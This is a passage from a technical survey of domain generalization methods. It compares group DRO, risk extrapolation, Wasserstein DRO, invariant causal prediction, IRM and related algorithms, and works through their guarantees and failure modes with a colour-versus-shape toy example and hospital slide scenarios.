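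For large neural networks, the choice between pooled ERM and group DRO may matter little. A network that fits all its training data has zero training error in every domain, so its largest training error across domains is also zero. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) cites experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which group DRO on such networks did no better than pooled ERM with strong regularisation.

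### The number of examples

A developer who draws the same number of examples from each of $k$ domains needs enough from every one to estimate the risks of all predictors there. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the total is of order $dk/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that a learner who decides during training where to sample next needs only about

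$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a known lower bound. With $d = 1{,}000$, fifty domains and an accuracy of 5 points, the two formulas give 20 million and 420,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary puts weights on the domains, and the learner picks the predictor with the lowest training error on the weighted data. The adversary then moves weight towards the domains where that predictor does badly, and the learner collects more examples from them. The algorithm finally outputs a random choice among predictors in the class.

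Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) had posed the question as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. The best bound at the time had an extra term, the smaller of $dk/\varepsilon$ and roughly $d/\varepsilon^4$, which adds a million examples in the case above. In *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, Peng (2023) independently came close to Zhang and colleagues' answer and concluded that learning from many distributions takes essentially no more data than learning from one.

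The random choice must be made separately for each prediction. Suppose one predictor is perfect at hospital A and wrong on 40% of slides at hospital B, and another does the reverse. Tossing a coin for each slide gives an expected error of 20% at both hospitals. But if a developer tosses the coin once and uses the selected predictor for every slide, one hospital has a 40% error rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the output must be a single predictor from the class, the number of samples needed in the worst case goes back up to order $dk/\varepsilon^2$.

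### Extrapolating beyond the training domains

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, enlarge the set by allowing negative weights in the mixture. They assume that new domains differ in the same ways as the training domains do, but perhaps by more. With two training domains, the most extreme combination puts weight $-t$ on the domain with the lower risk and $1+t$ on the other. If domain 2 has the higher risk, the extrapolated risk is

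$$(1+t)\,R_{D_2}(h) - t\,R_{D_1}(h) = R_{D_2}(h) + t\,\big[R_{D_2}(h) - R_{D_1}(h)\big]$$

For the colour rule this is $20\% + 10\% \times t$. For the shape rule it is 25% for every $t$, because the rule's risk is the same in both domains. The shape rule is therefore better when $t$ exceeds 0.5.

In this example, the combinations correspond to real domains in which colour is right with probability $80\% - 10\% \times t$. At $t = 0.5$, colour is right 75% of the time, as often as shape. The test domain, where colour is right 10% of the time, corresponds to $t = 7$. At $t = 8$ colour is never right, and beyond that some inputs would have negative probability.

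With $m$ training domains and no weight below $-t$, the largest extrapolated risk is

$$(1 + mt)\max_i R_{D_i}(h) - t\sum_{i} R_{D_i}(h)$$

At $t = 0$ this is the group DRO objective. As $t$ grows, the objective penalises differences between the risks more heavily, until only predictors with equal risks in all training domains remain acceptable. Krueger and colleagues found it more effective in practice to minimise the sum of the risks plus $b$ times their variance. In the two-bit example, this version selects the colour rule until $b$ passes about 53, then one of the two rules that tied for second place, which have 57.5% error in the test domain. It selects the shape rule only when $b$ passes 160.

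They compared the methods on the original coloured digits:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Min-max over the training domains | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Extrapolated min-max | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |

As the two-bit calculation predicts, min-max training without extrapolation still relies on colour.

The developer has to choose $t$ or $b$, and low error on the training domains does not show which value is right, because choosing it on held-out data from those domains favours the colour rule. For the table above, Krueger and colleagues reused the training settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, and they mark some of the results as tuned on the test set. On DomainBed, they chose settings using only held-out data from the training domains, and average accuracy on coloured digits was 52.1% with the variance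 penalty and 52.0% with pooled ERM.

The reason for choosing a large $t$ must therefore come from outside the data. A pathologist might know that staining varies far more between countries than between the hospitals in the training set. This knowledge helps only if staining differs at least somewhat between the training hospitals. If the colour rule were right 85% of the time in both training domains, its risk would be 15% in both, and no value of $t$ would penalise it.

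Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. If each domain's risk estimate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the extrapolated risk may be off by up to $(1+2t)\varepsilon$. With 10,000 examples from each domain, the risk estimates for all sixteen rules are within 1.9 points of the truth at 95% confidence, but at $t = 7$ this margin grows to 28 points. The gap between colour and shape is large enough to remain clear despite this error, but smaller gaps would not be.

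The method has a more serious problem when one domain is harder than another. Suppose the best rule has 5% error at one hospital and 15% at another, where the slides are blurred, and a poor rule has 20% at both. The best rule's extrapolated risk is $15\% + 10\% \times t$, while the poor rule's stays at 20%, so the method prefers the poor rule for any $t$ above 0.5, even though that rule has higher error at both hospitals. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish noise in the data from a poor fit, and it did badly in their experiments where noise varied between domains.

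### An online game of new domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that pooled ERM, or a version with added noise, is optimal for both mixtures and extrapolations in a game that lasts for many rounds. This is a different game from the one in which extrapolation favors the shape rule, so the two results need not conflict.

In round $s$, the learner chooses parameters $\theta_s$. The adversary then chooses weights on a fixed set of domains, which define a combined risk $f_s$, and the learner suffers the loss $f_s(\theta_s)$. The learner can use everything it has seen in earlier rounds. After $T$ rounds, its *regret* is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single choice in hindsight:

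$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} f_s(\theta_s) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{s=1}^{T} f_s(\theta)$$

Each domain's risk must be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning it is shaped like a bowl whose curvature is everywhere above some fixed positive value. Error rates and the training losses of deep networks do not have this shape.

For interpolation, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the adversary can play only mixtures of the domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that knowing this does not, in general, let a learner do much better than it could against arbitrary bowl-shaped losses, because regret against the best adversary still grows at least as fast as a constant times $\log T$. The constant depends on how much the domains pull the parameters in different directions, and it is zero if one choice is optimal in all of them. Retraining on all domains seen so far, which is pooled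 ERM, achieves regret of order $\log T$, so its average regret per round tends to zero at the best possible rate.

For extrapolation, the adversary may also use weights as low as $-t$. Subtracting one bowl from another can leave a surface with several valleys, or one that falls away at the edges. For example, the risks $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \theta^2/(2t)$ are both bowls, but giving them weights $1+t$ and $-t$ produces

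$$\big(t + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\theta^2 - t\,\theta^4$$

which rises on either side of zero and then falls. An adversary who reacts to each choice can use these two risks to make the regret of any deterministic algorithm grow in proportion to $T$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker adversary, who must fix the whole sequence of weights in advance. Even then, keeping the average regret close to zero is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two of them. An old formula expresses the size of this group as the minimum of a quadratic function, which the adversary can produce by subtracting one bowl-shaped risk from another. A learner with low regret would have to find the approximate minimum, and so estimate the size of the group to within a factor of two, which is NP-hard. They describe the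 resulting gap between interpolation and extrapolation as exponential, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P and NP differ.

With enough computing time, the learner can add a random term to the pooled training loss in each round and minimize the result exactly. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the weaker adversary, and no algorithm can do better in general. Over 10,000 rounds, the average regret is of order 0.01 for extrapolation and 0.001 for interpolation, ignoring constants. Extrapolation and interpolation therefore differ much less in the number of rounds they need than in computing time.

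The colour rule's failure is compatible with all this because regret is a total over many rounds, and the learner retrains after each one. Suppose the two-bit learner is given training domain 1, then training domain 2, then the test domain in every later round. The theorem does not cover this case, because error rates are not bowl-shaped, but retraining works in the same way. After the first two rounds, the colour rule has the lowest total error, 30% against 50% for shape, so pooled ERM uses it in the third round and is wrong 90% of the time. The totals are then 120% for colour and 75% for shape, so the learner switches to shape. After nine rounds in the test domain, it switches to the reversed colour rule.

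Over hundreds of rounds, one disastrous round hardly affects the average. But a hospital that installs a classifier once, with no labels to retrain it, faces only one round, which could be the disastrous one. Rosenfeld and colleagues intend their game to supplement the single-round worst case, which they consider suitable for safety-critical uses but too pessimistic for many others. ERM is optimal in their game but often fails in practice, which they take as a sign that reweighted training domains may be a poor model of new ones.

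### Sets defined by a distance

The set can also be a ball containing every distribution within a distance $r$ of the training distribution. In *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) of this kind, the distance is usually the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Training minimises the worst risk in the ball, and if the new domain is inside the ball, its risk is at most that worst risk.

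Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss in a particular new domain $T$ after training on data from a source $S$. Let $L$ be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the lowest achievable expected losses in the two domains. Leaving out sampling error, the bounds are

$$\text{ERM:}\quad L\,W(S,T) + J_S - J_T$$

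$$\text{DRO:}\quad L\max\big(W(S,T) - r,\,0\big) + \Lambda_r + J_S - J_T$$

Here $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the expected loss of the source-optimal decision can increase anywhere in the ball. A larger radius reduces the first term of the DRO bound but increases $\Lambda_r$. Earlier bounds of this type only got worse as the radius grew, so they gave no reason to choose a large radius.

The comparison overstates DRO's advantage. With unlimited data and a single best decision for the source, ERM finds that decision. By definition, moving from the source to the nearest distribution in the ball raises this decision's loss by at most $\Lambda_r$. Moving from there to the new domain adds at most $L$ times the remaining distance. ERM therefore also satisfies the DRO bound for every radius, so the theorem does not prove that DRO does better when data are plentiful.

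Li and colleagues also study *robust satisficing*, which accepts a small extra loss $\epsilon$ on the training data in exchange for a loss that rises more slowly as the distribution moves away. Its bound replaces $L$ in the ERM formula with a smaller number and adds $\epsilon$. In their example, the loss is $|1 - xz|$ for a decision $x$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ is always 1 in training. ERM chooses $x = 1$, as does DRO with any radius below 1, while robust satisficing chooses $x = 1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss for robust satisficing is 0.35 if $z$ rises to 1.5 and 0.55 if $z$ falls to 0.5, while the loss for the other two is 0.5 in both cases.

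The better method therefore depends on what the developer knows about the change. Li and colleagues' analysis favours DRO when the developer knows the size of the change but not its direction, because the radius can be set to that size. Robust satisficing can have the better bound when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. Results from simulated stock-ordering problems were broadly consistent with this, though the ranking also depended on the cost of ordering early. Li and colleagues see no principled way to choose either method's settings without any such knowledge.

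A distance can also count all changes equally when only some are plausible. In the two-bit example, let the distance between two examples be the number of bits, among shape, colour and label, in which they differ. The test domain differs from the training mixture by a change of colour in 75% of examples, so the distance between them is 0.75. But a ball of that radius around the mixture also contains every domain where shape or the label changes just as often. Changing the label makes any correct answer wrong, so every rule's worst risk over a ball of radius $r$ is its mixture risk plus $r$, up to 100%. For $r$ below 0.75, min-max training therefore ranks the rules as pooled ERM does, and picks colour. At 0.75, the guaranteed upper bound on risk is 90% for colour and 100% for shape.

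Choosing a more selective set requires describing which changes can occur. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, include every domain that can be produced by transforming the inputs, for example by changing the stain or lighting, and assume that these transformations do not affect the label. A predictor that gives the same answer before and after every such transformation has the same risk throughout the set, so the min-max problem reduces to ordinary risk minimisation among such predictors. In the two-bit example, requiring the same answer for both colours leaves shape, reversed shape and the two constant rules, of which shape is best. Robey and colleagues learn the transformations from the training domains, so the set may omit kinds of change that do not appear in those domains.

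### Matching the worst predictor that the evidence permits

Each of these sets reflects an assumption about how new domains relate to old ones. Dwork and colleagues, in *Rural Readiness*, make no such assumption and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. To make a guarantee possible in this setting, they weaken it, as described earlier, and require only that the learner do about as well as the worst predictor that the training domains have not ruled out.

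Formally, let the *benchmark set* $\mathcal{B}$ contain every predictor in the class with an error of at most $\beta$ in each of the $k$ training domains. The learner's output $\hat{h}$ must satisfy

$$R_T(\hat{h}) \;\le\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{B}} R_T(h) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every domain } T$$

The only assumption is that some predictor in the class has error at most $\alpha < \beta$ in every training domain, though it may do badly in the new domain. Any member of the benchmark set meets the requirement, so the task is to find one from limited data.

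With the original two training domains, the guarantee was an error of at most 90% in the test domain. More varied training domains make this guarantee far stronger. Suppose there are twenty, and in one of them colour is right only 10% of the time, while the rest resemble the original two. With a threshold of 26%, only the shape rule succeeds in all twenty, so it is the only rule in the benchmark set. The guarantee in the test domain is then an error of at most 25% plus $\varepsilon$.

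Up to logarithmic factors, and for the hardest classes of VC dimension $d$, the number of labelled training examples needed is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; k\,\big(d + \ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, fifty domains, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, this is about two million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The factor $k$ contrasts with multi-distribution learning, where $k$ and $d$ are added rather than multiplied. In Dwork and colleagues' proof, one hidden predictor has error $\alpha$ in all training domains, and each of the others has error $\alpha$ in all but one, where its error is slightly above $\beta$. The factor $k$ arises because the learner must find the hidden predictor, and data from one domain do not help it rule out predictors that fail in another.

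A multi-distribution learner could avoid this work by choosing at random among the other predictors. In any one training domain, only a fraction $1/k$ of them fail, so the average error there is barely above $\alpha$. But in the new domain each of them is wrong half the time, so the random choice does no better than guessing, while the hidden predictor is always right.

The requirement falls sharply if the benchmark set also admits predictors that exceed the threshold in a small share $\gamma$ of the training domains. For $\gamma$ between $1/k$ and one quarter, the number of examples becomes

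$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

At $\gamma = 10\%$, the case above needs about 400,000 examples, whether there are 50 domains or 500. The learner no longer has to sample from every domain. One of the paper's algorithms repeatedly picks a domain at random, draws a small batch of examples from it, and records which predictors have a batch error above the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It returns the predictor that exceeds this threshold in the fewest batches.

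The relaxation that gives this saving also weakens the guarantee. In the example with twenty domains, $\gamma = 5\%$ permits failure in one domain. The colour rule fails only in the domain with misleading colours, so it is back in the benchmark set, and the guarantee for the test domain returns to 90%. The relaxed version suits a developer who suspects that a few training domains are faulty, but it is dangerous when the unusual domain is the informative one.

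The relaxed version also improves the earlier guarantee for domains drawn at random. If one predictor has error at most $\alpha$ in almost all of these domains, then for fixed $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, roughly $d$ labelled examples in total are enough, compared with roughly $kd$ in the analysis of min-max training. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the share of new domains on which failure is allowed rises by about $\gamma$.

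One might hope that a few labelled slides from the new hospital would reduce the need for training data. In the worst case they do not. Dwork and colleagues prove that the lower bound on training examples stays the same, up to constants, until the number of labelled examples from the new domain reaches the order of

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This many examples is also enough to learn from the new domain alone. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, that means about 400,000 examples, or about 20,000 if the benchmark predictors make no errors in the new domain. In the hard problems used to prove this result, a small sample is not enough to identify the hidden predictor among the many candidates, and identifying it takes at least as much training data as before.

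Easier problems can behave quite differently. In the two-bit example, only four rules meet a 25% error threshold in the original training domains. On twenty labelled images from the test domain, the colour rule would get about eighteen wrong and the shape rule about five, a large enough difference to choose between them.

The guarantee is empty whenever some predictor in the benchmark set fails completely in the new domain, because the learner then meets it whatever predictor it returns. This happens easily with a rich class. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in training, a class of large neural networks may well contain one that does well at every training hospital but gets every new image wrong.

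## Guarantees from a relation that stays the same across domains

A worst-case guarantee needs a specified set of domains, which can be defined by what all the domains have in common. Invariance methods assume that some features predict the label in the same way in every domain, while anything else may change. In the two-bit example, shape is such a feature because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, whereas colour's relation to the label changes between domains.

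The usual reason for expecting stable features is causal. Hospitals may differ in how many patients smoke and which scanners they use, but smoking affects the risk of lung cancer in much the same way at all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general principle that if domains differ only through changes to variables other than the label, the label's distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. The distribution may differ between domains if it is conditioned on only some of the direct causes, or on indirect causes instead.

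An invariant predictor, which uses only the stable features, has a worst-case guarantee. For linear regression, Fan, Fang and colleagues prove in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) that the best such predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over all domains that preserve the stable relation, within limits on how widely the variables can vary. Similarly, in the two-bit example, if colour could be right anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, the shape rule's largest error would still be 25%, and every other rule's would be larger. Finding the stable features using only the training domains is the hard part.

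### Testing which features are stable

*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, has two steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the label has the same distribution given those features in all training domains. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$.
2. Return the features that belong to every subset that passed.

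Let $S^*$ be a set of features whose relation to the label really is stable, such as the direct causes, and let $\hat{S}$ be the set that the procedure returns. Then

$$\Pr\big[\hat{S} \subseteq S^*\big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The procedure returns only features common to all the subsets that passed, so if $S^*$ passes its test, every returned feature belongs to $S^*$. A valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so testing many other subsets does not weaken it.

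In the two-bit example, shape passes because it is right 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour fails because it is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this difference with about 200 examples from each domain, and a 90% chance with about 260. Rejecting the pair of shape and colour takes slightly more data. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 90% from 89% would take about 15,000 examples per domain.

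The fourth subset, the empty set, passes if the proportion of positive labels is the same in every domain. Here it is 50% in each. Shape and the empty set have no features in common, so the procedure returns no features. If 80% of the images in domain 2 had a positive shape bit, 65% of its labels would be positive, compared with 50% in domain 1. The empty set would then fail, and the procedure would return shape.

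Peters and colleagues made the method this cautious to avoid false claims about causes. It almost never returns any features when there is only one training domain, and more varied domains can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify. The guarantee covers which features the method returns, but not the error of a predictor in a new domain. The relation between an incomplete set of causes and the label can change between domains, so a predictor built on $\hat{S}$ may still fail.

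The method also has to test every subset of the features, and thirty features have over a billion subsets. For photographs, the features would be pixels, and no set of pixels causes the label in any useful sense. The method also requires the noise in the label to be equally large in every domain. If smoking predicted a patient's lung capacity by the same formula at two hospitals, but one hospital measured lung capacity less precisely, the test could reject smoking.

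### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, to remove these limits. It learns the features instead of selecting them from a list. A representation $\Phi$ turns each input into features, and a classifier $w$ makes a prediction from them. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total training risk, on condition that the same $w$ is the best classifier for these features in every training domain:

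$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{D_i}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_{D_i}(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } i$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the condition means that the average label given the features is the same in every domain. The amount of noise around that average may vary.

With squared loss in the two-bit example, the best prediction from colour alone has magnitude 0.8 in training domain 1 and 0.6 in training domain 2, so no single classifier is optimal in both. The best prediction from shape has magnitude 0.5 in both, so shape meets the condition. A representation that discards everything also meets it, with a prediction of 0, but its loss is higher, so IRM picks shape. Under 0-1 loss, colour would meet the condition too, because answering with the colour bit is the best use of colour in both domains.

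The condition contains a separate optimisation problem for each domain, which makes IRM hard to carry out. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the predictor's output by a number $w$ and penalises any domain where a small change from $w = 1$ would lower the loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ R_{D_i}(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_{D_i}(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The pooled predictor is overconfident in training domain 2 and underconfident in domain 1, so its penalty is nonzero in both. With half the squared error as the loss, its squared derivatives add up to only 0.0036, and its two training losses add up to 0.436, against 0.75 for shape. Shape therefore has the better score only when the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 87.

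Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for a linear case. The label is a linear function of some stable hidden variables plus noise, and the inputs are a linear scrambling of these variables with others that may depend on the noise. Suppose there are $d$ input dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them. If the classifier is optimal in at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains that differ in sufficiently varied ways, it is optimal in all domains that preserve the stable relation. In their main simulation, $d$ was 20 and ten dimensions were stable, so the theorem asks for twelve domains. They used three, and IRM still recovered the correct weights more accurately than pooled ERM or invariant causal prediction. They attempted a similar theorem for nonlinear representations but could not prove one.

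### How many domains IRM needs

The linear theorem does not cover smaller numbers of domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze this case for a classification model. Given the label $y$, each example's stable features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain. Its $d_e$ unstable features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$. The learner sees a linear mixture of both and has unlimited data per domain. Apart from degenerate cases, the exact solution of IRM is the invariant predictor if the number of domains $m$ is greater than $d_e$. If $m$ is at most $d_e$, the solution relies on unstable features.

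The reason is that unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose tint and contrast both have variance 1. On cancerous slides their averages are 3 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 3 at hospital B, with the opposite signs on healthy slides. Each feature is more informative at one hospital than at the other, but their sum has an average of 4 at both. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same at A and B, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Using it also lowers the training risk, so IRM favors it. At a third hospital where both averages are 1, the sum would average only 2, showing that it isn't stable.

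In general, the learner needs a direction $p$ in the space of unstable features with

$$p \cdot \mu_i = \sigma_i^2\, c \qquad \text{for every training domain } i$$

for some constant $c$. The log-odds of the label given this combination are then $2c$ times its value in every domain. These are $m$ equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and they have a solution if there are no more equations than unknowns and the averages are linearly independent. Two domains are enough in the two-bit example because it has only one unstable feature. Images from hospitals could differ in hundreds of ways, and few studies have hundreds of hospitals.

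For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant but is not. It uses only stable features on inputs near the training data and behaves like pooled ERM on all others. With 1,000 unstable features, it can differ from the invariant predictor on as few as three in 100 trillion training inputs, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a new domain whose unstable features lie far enough from those in training, it behaves like pooled ERM on nearly every input. If those features also point strongly enough to the wrong label, its error is above 97%.

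As in the two-worlds argument, the training data do not determine what a flexible predictor does elsewhere. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly, but not that training a network would produce it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The construction therefore does not apply to the two-bit example, where all domains share the same four inputs.

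### The gap between the penalty and the idea

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which occurs even with four possible inputs and unlimited data. They made shape right 90% of the time in every domain, and colour right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. All the predictors below follow shape, so they have the same error rate of 10%. They differ in how much their confidence depends on colour:

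| Predictor | Output when bits agree | Output when they conflict | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on colour more than pooled ERM does and has a higher test loss. (Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for pooled ERM, but the loss calculated from its outputs is 0.30.)

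The cause is that the penalty depends only on whether scaling all outputs up or down together would reduce the loss in each domain, while IRM's condition applies to each output value separately. A predictor can therefore be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others and still have zero penalty, because the two errors cancel. More domains do not help, because the penalised derivative is a linear function of how often colour predicts the label correctly, so if it is zero at two values, it is zero at all of them.

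In experiments with coloured digits, the failure was milder than in theory. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as pooled ERM, and did clearly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately. On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 did much better than pooled ERM across random training settings. But choosing a setting by its performance on the training domains gave a predictor with a higher test loss than always answering 0. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test domain to choose their setting.

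Sampling noise can also make the strict form of IRMv1 fail. When colour predicts the label correctly in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases in three training domains, both IRM and the strict form of IRMv1 find the shape predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed the reliabilities of shape and colour by up to half a percentage point, about the typical error in estimating shape's reliability from 7,500 examples per domain. No informative predictor was exactly stable after this change, and the strict form of IRMv1 returned 0 for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the amount of data as well as on the problem.

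Whether IRMv1 beats pooled ERM also depends on the size of the true weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, repeated a regression test with true weights of different sizes. IRMv1 beat pooled ERM in all four settings when the weights were moderate and lost in all four when they were small.

The stable features may also be distributed differently in each domain, as when one hospital has more smokers. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) show that risk extrapolation can then fail even with unlimited data, because the difference makes some domains harder than others. IRM remains correct in principle but needs more data. Their method reweights examples so that the stable features have matching distributions before it compares risks. For linear regression, they prove that it discards the unstable features,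 but again only when there are more domains than unstable features.

### Predictors that fit all the training data

When a large network fits every training example with high confidence, the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero, whichever features the network uses. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, in some settings, no method that fits all the training data can find an invariant predictor, although other methods can.

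Their inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. Given the label $y$, an input is $y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$ plus Gaussian noise, where $\mu_c$ is the stable signal and $\mu_s$ the unstable one. The number $\theta$ varies between domains from $-1$ to $1$. Take one training domain with $\theta = 1$ and another with $\theta = 0$. In so many dimensions, any linear classifier that a learner can find behaves like a weighted sum of the training examples:

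$$\mathbf{w} = \sum_j \beta_j y_j \mathbf{x}_j$$

The noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the classifier fits example $j$ mainly through that example's own weight $\beta_j$. To fit all the examples with some margin, it must give each a positive weight. But every example from the first domain also contains the unstable signal, and nothing in the second domain cancels it. If half of the total weight is on the first domain and the unstable signal has at least twice the squared length of the stable one, the classifier depends on the unstable signal at least as much as on the stable one. The contributions of the two signals then cancel for some negative $\theta$, and the error is 50%.

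A classifier without this dependence would need zero or negative weights on some examples from the first domain, and so would fit them poorly. Wald and colleagues give a two-stage method that accepts such errors and reaches any desired worst-case error in the same settings, with 99% probability. The classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ also fits the training data in these settings, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from the others that fit.

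The theorem covers linear classifiers in settings chosen to be hard. When the two domains supply equal amounts of data and the required margin is small, it applies only if $\theta$ in the second domain is near zero or positive and the stable signal is much weaker than the unstable one. It still gives a reason to stop training early or regularise strongly when using an invariance penalty.

### Methods that need fewer domains

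IRM needs more domains than there are unstable features partly because it doesn't use some of the available information. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, which is a stronger condition than IRM requires. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses this stronger condition directly.

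The first algorithm, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs that have a positive label in each domain. These averages can differ between domains only because of unstable features. The algorithm finds the directions in which they differ, removes those directions from the data, and runs pooled ERM on what is left. In the two-bit example, the average shape and colour bits for positive labels are (0.5, 0.8) in training domain 1 and (0.5, 0.6) in training domain 2. Only the colour average differs, so the algorithm removes colour and keeps shape. ISR-Mean still needs $d_e + 1$ domains to find every unstable direction, but it avoids the difficult optimisation in IRM.

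The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead. If the unstable features have variance $\sigma_1^2$ in one domain and $\sigma_2^2$ in another, the difference between the covariance matrices of positive examples is

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

where $B$ describes how the unstable features enter the input. This matrix contains all the unstable directions at once, so two domains are enough. The price is a strong assumption, that all unstable features have the same variance within a domain and that this variance differs between the two domains. If the variances are close, sampling noise can hide the difference.

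*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption by allowing the unstable features to have any covariance matrix of bounded size, plus a random matrix drawn separately for each domain. Its algorithm takes a small group of domains and finds the largest set of directions in which the inputs with a given label have the same covariance throughout the group. It then repeats the search within those directions, using a new group. A combination of unstable features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the unstable directions, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$.

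Chen and colleagues prove that pooled ERM and IRM can still fail under the same assumptions with $d_e$ or fewer domains. They also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of domains, but consider it too dependent on the exact model to be useful.

Fan and colleagues reach a small number of domains in another way, by assuming that the features are known variables and not an unknown mixture. Their method for linear regression, environment-invariant least squares, minimises

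$$\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[(y - \beta^\top x)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_{i} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[(y - \beta^\top x)\,x_j\big]\Big)^2$$

The second term penalises any variable the method uses that is still correlated with the prediction error in some domain. The first term prevents the method from selecting no variables, as invariant causal prediction often does. For large enough $\gamma$, the method finds the correct weights if every set of variables that would mislead pooled regression has different best weights in at least two domains. The same two domains can satisfy this condition for every such set. For example, the best weights for tint and contrast are in the ratio 3 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 3 at hospital B, so the method rejects the pair. IRM fails in this case because it can treat the sum of tint and contrast as a single feature.

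| Method | Main assumptions | Training domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, solved exactly | Gaussian features, linear mixture | $d_e + 1$ |
| ISR-Mean | Same, with varied averages | $d_e + 1$ |
| ISR-Mean for $k$ classes | Same, with varied averages for each class | $d_e/k + 1$, rounded up |
| ISR-Cov | Same, with one variance per domain that changes | 2 |
| Iterative feature matching | Same, with randomly perturbed covariances | order of $\ln d_e$ |
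| Environment-invariant least squares | Known variables, stable linear relation | 2 at best |

With 1,000 unstable features and ten classes, the multi-class version of ISR-Mean needs 101 domains instead of 1,001. The proofs for all the methods except the last assume unlimited data per domain, while Fan and colleagues also bound the error from finite samples. None of the proofs covers a deep network trained on images. Wang and colleagues apply their algorithms to the features of trained networks and report better accuracy on the groups where the networks did worst. The theorem would hold there only if those features followed the linear model.

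### When pooled ERM finds the invariant predictor

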